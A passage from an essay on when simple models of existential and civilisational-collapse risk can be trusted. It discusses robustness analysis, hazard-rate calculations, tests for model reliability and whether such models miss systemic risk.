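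Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model has false assumptions, so this standard would rule out all models. For them, the test is whether the false assumptions are likely to push the result in the same direction. In some economic models of where firms settle, industry clusters together when transport is cheap. This result holds whether the cost of transport rises linearly with distance or is modelled as a fraction of the goods lost on the way (an "iceberg" cost). Both assumptions are false, but there is no obvious reason why they should bias the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues also expect rival researchers to look for assumptions that break a result. They concede that robustness analysis will not help if a field never questions its core assumptions.

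That concession matters more for existential risk than for economics. The field is small, and many of its models build on earlier ones. Sittler, Thorstad and Muñoz Morán, for example, all built on Ord's model. If all four versions share a wrong assumption, their agreement adds little evidence for the result.

Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, poses a related dilemma. When a modeller replaces a doubtful assumption, the new one is either true, in which case she could have used it from the start and didn't need robustness, or another idealisation, in which case the doubt remains. This is a good objection to swapping one formula for another, but she can instead replace the formula with a condition weak enough that we have reason to believe it. Kuorikoski and colleagues mention this in a footnote, where "Y is proportional to X" becomes "Y increases with X". The weaker assumption can be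 true even though nobody knows the exact relationship.

Lehtinen, one of the three philosophers who wrote about economic models, argues that Orzack and Sober are right only about direct evidence for a robust result. Data can also support the result indirectly by supporting a model's other implications, and most models have many. We can't observe whether growth lowers humanity's total extinction risk, but we can observe how much societies spend on safety as they become richer. That spending has risen, which fits badly with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, where the planner spends nothing on safety before 2049. A model that had predicted the rise would deserve more trust.

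### When the shape of risk decides the answer

Sometimes richer models disagree so much that there is no common result to explain. Sepulveda-Jimenez asks how likely civilisation is to collapse irrecoverably within 1,000 years, a question he calls "deliberately ill-posed". His median answers range from about 1% to 49%.

He ties the natural risk to the bound from humanity's survival record, then updates his estimates with forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters discussed such risks. Even after these steps, which should help the models agree, the differences between them are larger than the uncertainty within each one.

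Forecasts for 2100 can't settle the matter because very different long-run risks are consistent with the same risk this century. Everyone in the table puts the risk of collapse over the coming century at 5%.

| Hazard after the first century | Chance of collapse within 1,000 years |
| --- | --- |
| Falls to zero | 5% |
| Halves every century | 10% |
| Stays the same | 40% |
| Rises by a fifth every century | 74% |

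Another problem is that the forecasts are about extinction, while the models are about collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez includes a factor relating the two, but finds that the data can't determine its value, so the result stays close to whatever he assumed at the start. He concludes that any single figure for long-term existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure.

The evidence supports this over a 1,000-year horizon, although the full range from 1% to 49% may exaggerate the problem. The lowest figure is labelled "post-alignment", which presumably means it assumes people have already made AI safe. If so, part of the range comes from asking about different situations. All the medians are below 50%, but the models draw on the same forecasts, so their agreement is poor evidence that collapse is less likely than not.

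### Tests to apply before trusting a simple model

A result can survive a change to a number, an assumption or the whole modelling method. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, call these parameter, structural and representational robustness. The Volterra principle has representational robustness, the most demanding kind, because it also appears in computer simulations that follow individual animals instead of total populations. Changing the risk in the constant-risk model from 20% to 10% is a much weaker check than letting the risk vary over time.

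The following tests help to predict whether a simple result will survive a richer model.

| Test | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Does the answer move in one direction as the doubtful input changes? | More risk in any later century always makes surviving this one less valuable, so the lowest and highest plausible later risks give bounds. |
| Is there a proof that doesn't need particular formulas? | If hazard depends only on technology, faster progress lowers any finite cumulative risk, whatever the hazard curve looks like. |
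| Has anyone searched for a counterexample? | The same result fails if safety improves on its own timetable. |
| Does the added detail change the chance of a very long future? | Replacing a certain risk of 20% per century with a 1% chance that it is only 0.1% raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 14. |
| Does it link things that the simple model treats as independent? | Different kinds of auction raise the same expected revenue under certain conditions, but not if the bidders' valuations depend on one another. |

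Levins gives an example of the first test. Early geneticists wanted to know whether weak natural selection could cause evolution. If the strength of selection varied between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects would be between those of constant selection at the two values, so the geneticists could safely leave the variation out. But Levins notes that the same variation can be essential for a different question.

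The answer can fall outside the range found by testing only the highest and lowest values of an input. In the time-of-perils example, a relative cut in this century's risk was worth more when the risk was 20% than when it was 2% or 50%.

A proof that doesn't assume particular formulas covers cases nobody has thought of, but only for the result it proves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general argument supports the sign of the effect of acceleration, under their conditions, but not the 65% chance of survival in their simulation.

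When no proof exists, a failed search for counterexamples is some evidence for a result. The evidence is stronger when the searcher is a critic who wants the result to fail, because a critic will usually try harder than the person who published it. Finding a counterexample can be even more useful. Houkes and colleagues describe a result about how communication networks affect scientists' choice between theories. Several differently built models reproduced it, but a model of scientists exchanging arguments didn't. Comparing the models showed which assumptions the result needed, and so where it applies.

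Whether a very long future matters depends on the question. In the table's example, adding a 1% chance of low risk raises the chance of surviving the next century only from 80% to 80.2%. A government planning for the next hundred years could ignore that difference, but someone estimating the total value of the future could not ignore the 1% chance, because most of the expected value now comes from it.

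Links between variables are the easiest thing to miss, because a simple model may include both variables and treat each one sensibly. In an earlier example, averaging present risk and the value of the future separately overvalued a safety programme by a factor of about 50. Some added detail doesn't affect the results. For example, if a Markov chain passes the test for merging states, splitting the merged states again doesn't change any answer about the merged groups.

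### Do simple models miss systemic risk?

Some researchers on existential risk think that simple models leave out the main source of danger. Food, finance, energy and trade depend on one another, so a shock to one can spread to the rest. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption near an important trade route could do far more harm by interrupting supplies than by its ash. These researchers think a catastrophe might come from several disasters that humanity could survive one at a time, and that society's vulnerability could matter as much as the hazards themselves, so it makes little sense to ask which single hazard could kill everyone. They also think such systems are too complex to forecast, so precise probabilities give false confidence.

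The objection is right about lists of separate dangers. Suppose two disasters each have a 20% chance of happening this century, and neither could cause extinction by itself. A list of direct extinction risks gives a total of zero. But if the two together would kill everyone, the true risk is 4% if they are independent, and it could be as high as 20% if one always brought on the other.

The sum in the three-danger example would fail in the same way if each percentage covered only extinctions that a danger could cause alone. But we can still bound the risk. An extinction that requires both disasters can't be more likely than either one, so its probability is at most 20%. This bound is loose, but it holds however the two disasters interact.

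Interactions also make it misleading to divide the total risk between causes. In this example, preventing either disaster would remove the whole 4%, so the two shares would add up to twice the total. Ord's estimate for war between great powers allows for interactions by counting the other dangers that war makes worse. He also gives unforeseen human-made dangers about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so his total isn't limited to hazards he can describe.

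Many results about long-term risk use a hazard rate instead of a list of causes. The rate covers every cause of catastrophe, including chains of events that nobody has imagined. If a government learned that its systems were more connected than it had thought, it should raise its estimate of the hazard rate, but the formula for survival would stay the same. Simple models can also include some connections. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg (2017) starts with a constant risk of extinction and then adds correlated risks, population growth and transition risks. He concludes that reducing ongoing risks early is important.

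Simple models have a more serious problem when events in one century affect the risk in later ones. A disaster that humanity survives may leave it with weaker institutions or fewer resources, which would raise the risk in later centuries. A programme that prevents such a disaster would then also lower later risk, so the formula for a programme that affects only this century would not apply.

The effect can be large. Suppose that risk is 20% in every century and a programme lowers it to 18% in this one. The constant-risk model values the programme at 0.1v. If the programme also leaves the world slightly less fragile, so that risk in every later century is 19% instead of 20%, it is worth

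0.82v/0.19 − 0.8v/0.2 ≈ 0.32v,

or more than three times as much. One percentage point of lasting fragility matters more here than two percentage points of immediate risk.

Levins's 1993 reply gives reasons to doubt that a much more detailed model of the world would help us predict the long-term future. He observed that very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not predicted noticeably better than simpler ones. Extra connections between variables can make a model's results more sensitive to every input, so its predictions can become less reliable even when the new inputs are as accurate as the old ones.

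Levins also argues that detail can make a model less realistic. Saying that plants need nutrients is reasonable, but a model that includes only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a single hazard rate covers every route to extinction, while a model with ten links between food, trade and finance leaves out the other routes. The extra detail is useful if those ten links are the ones a government can change. For example, a government choosing between protecting food supplies and monitoring new diseases needs to know how a famine and a pandemic would make each other worse, which it can't learn from a single hazard rate.
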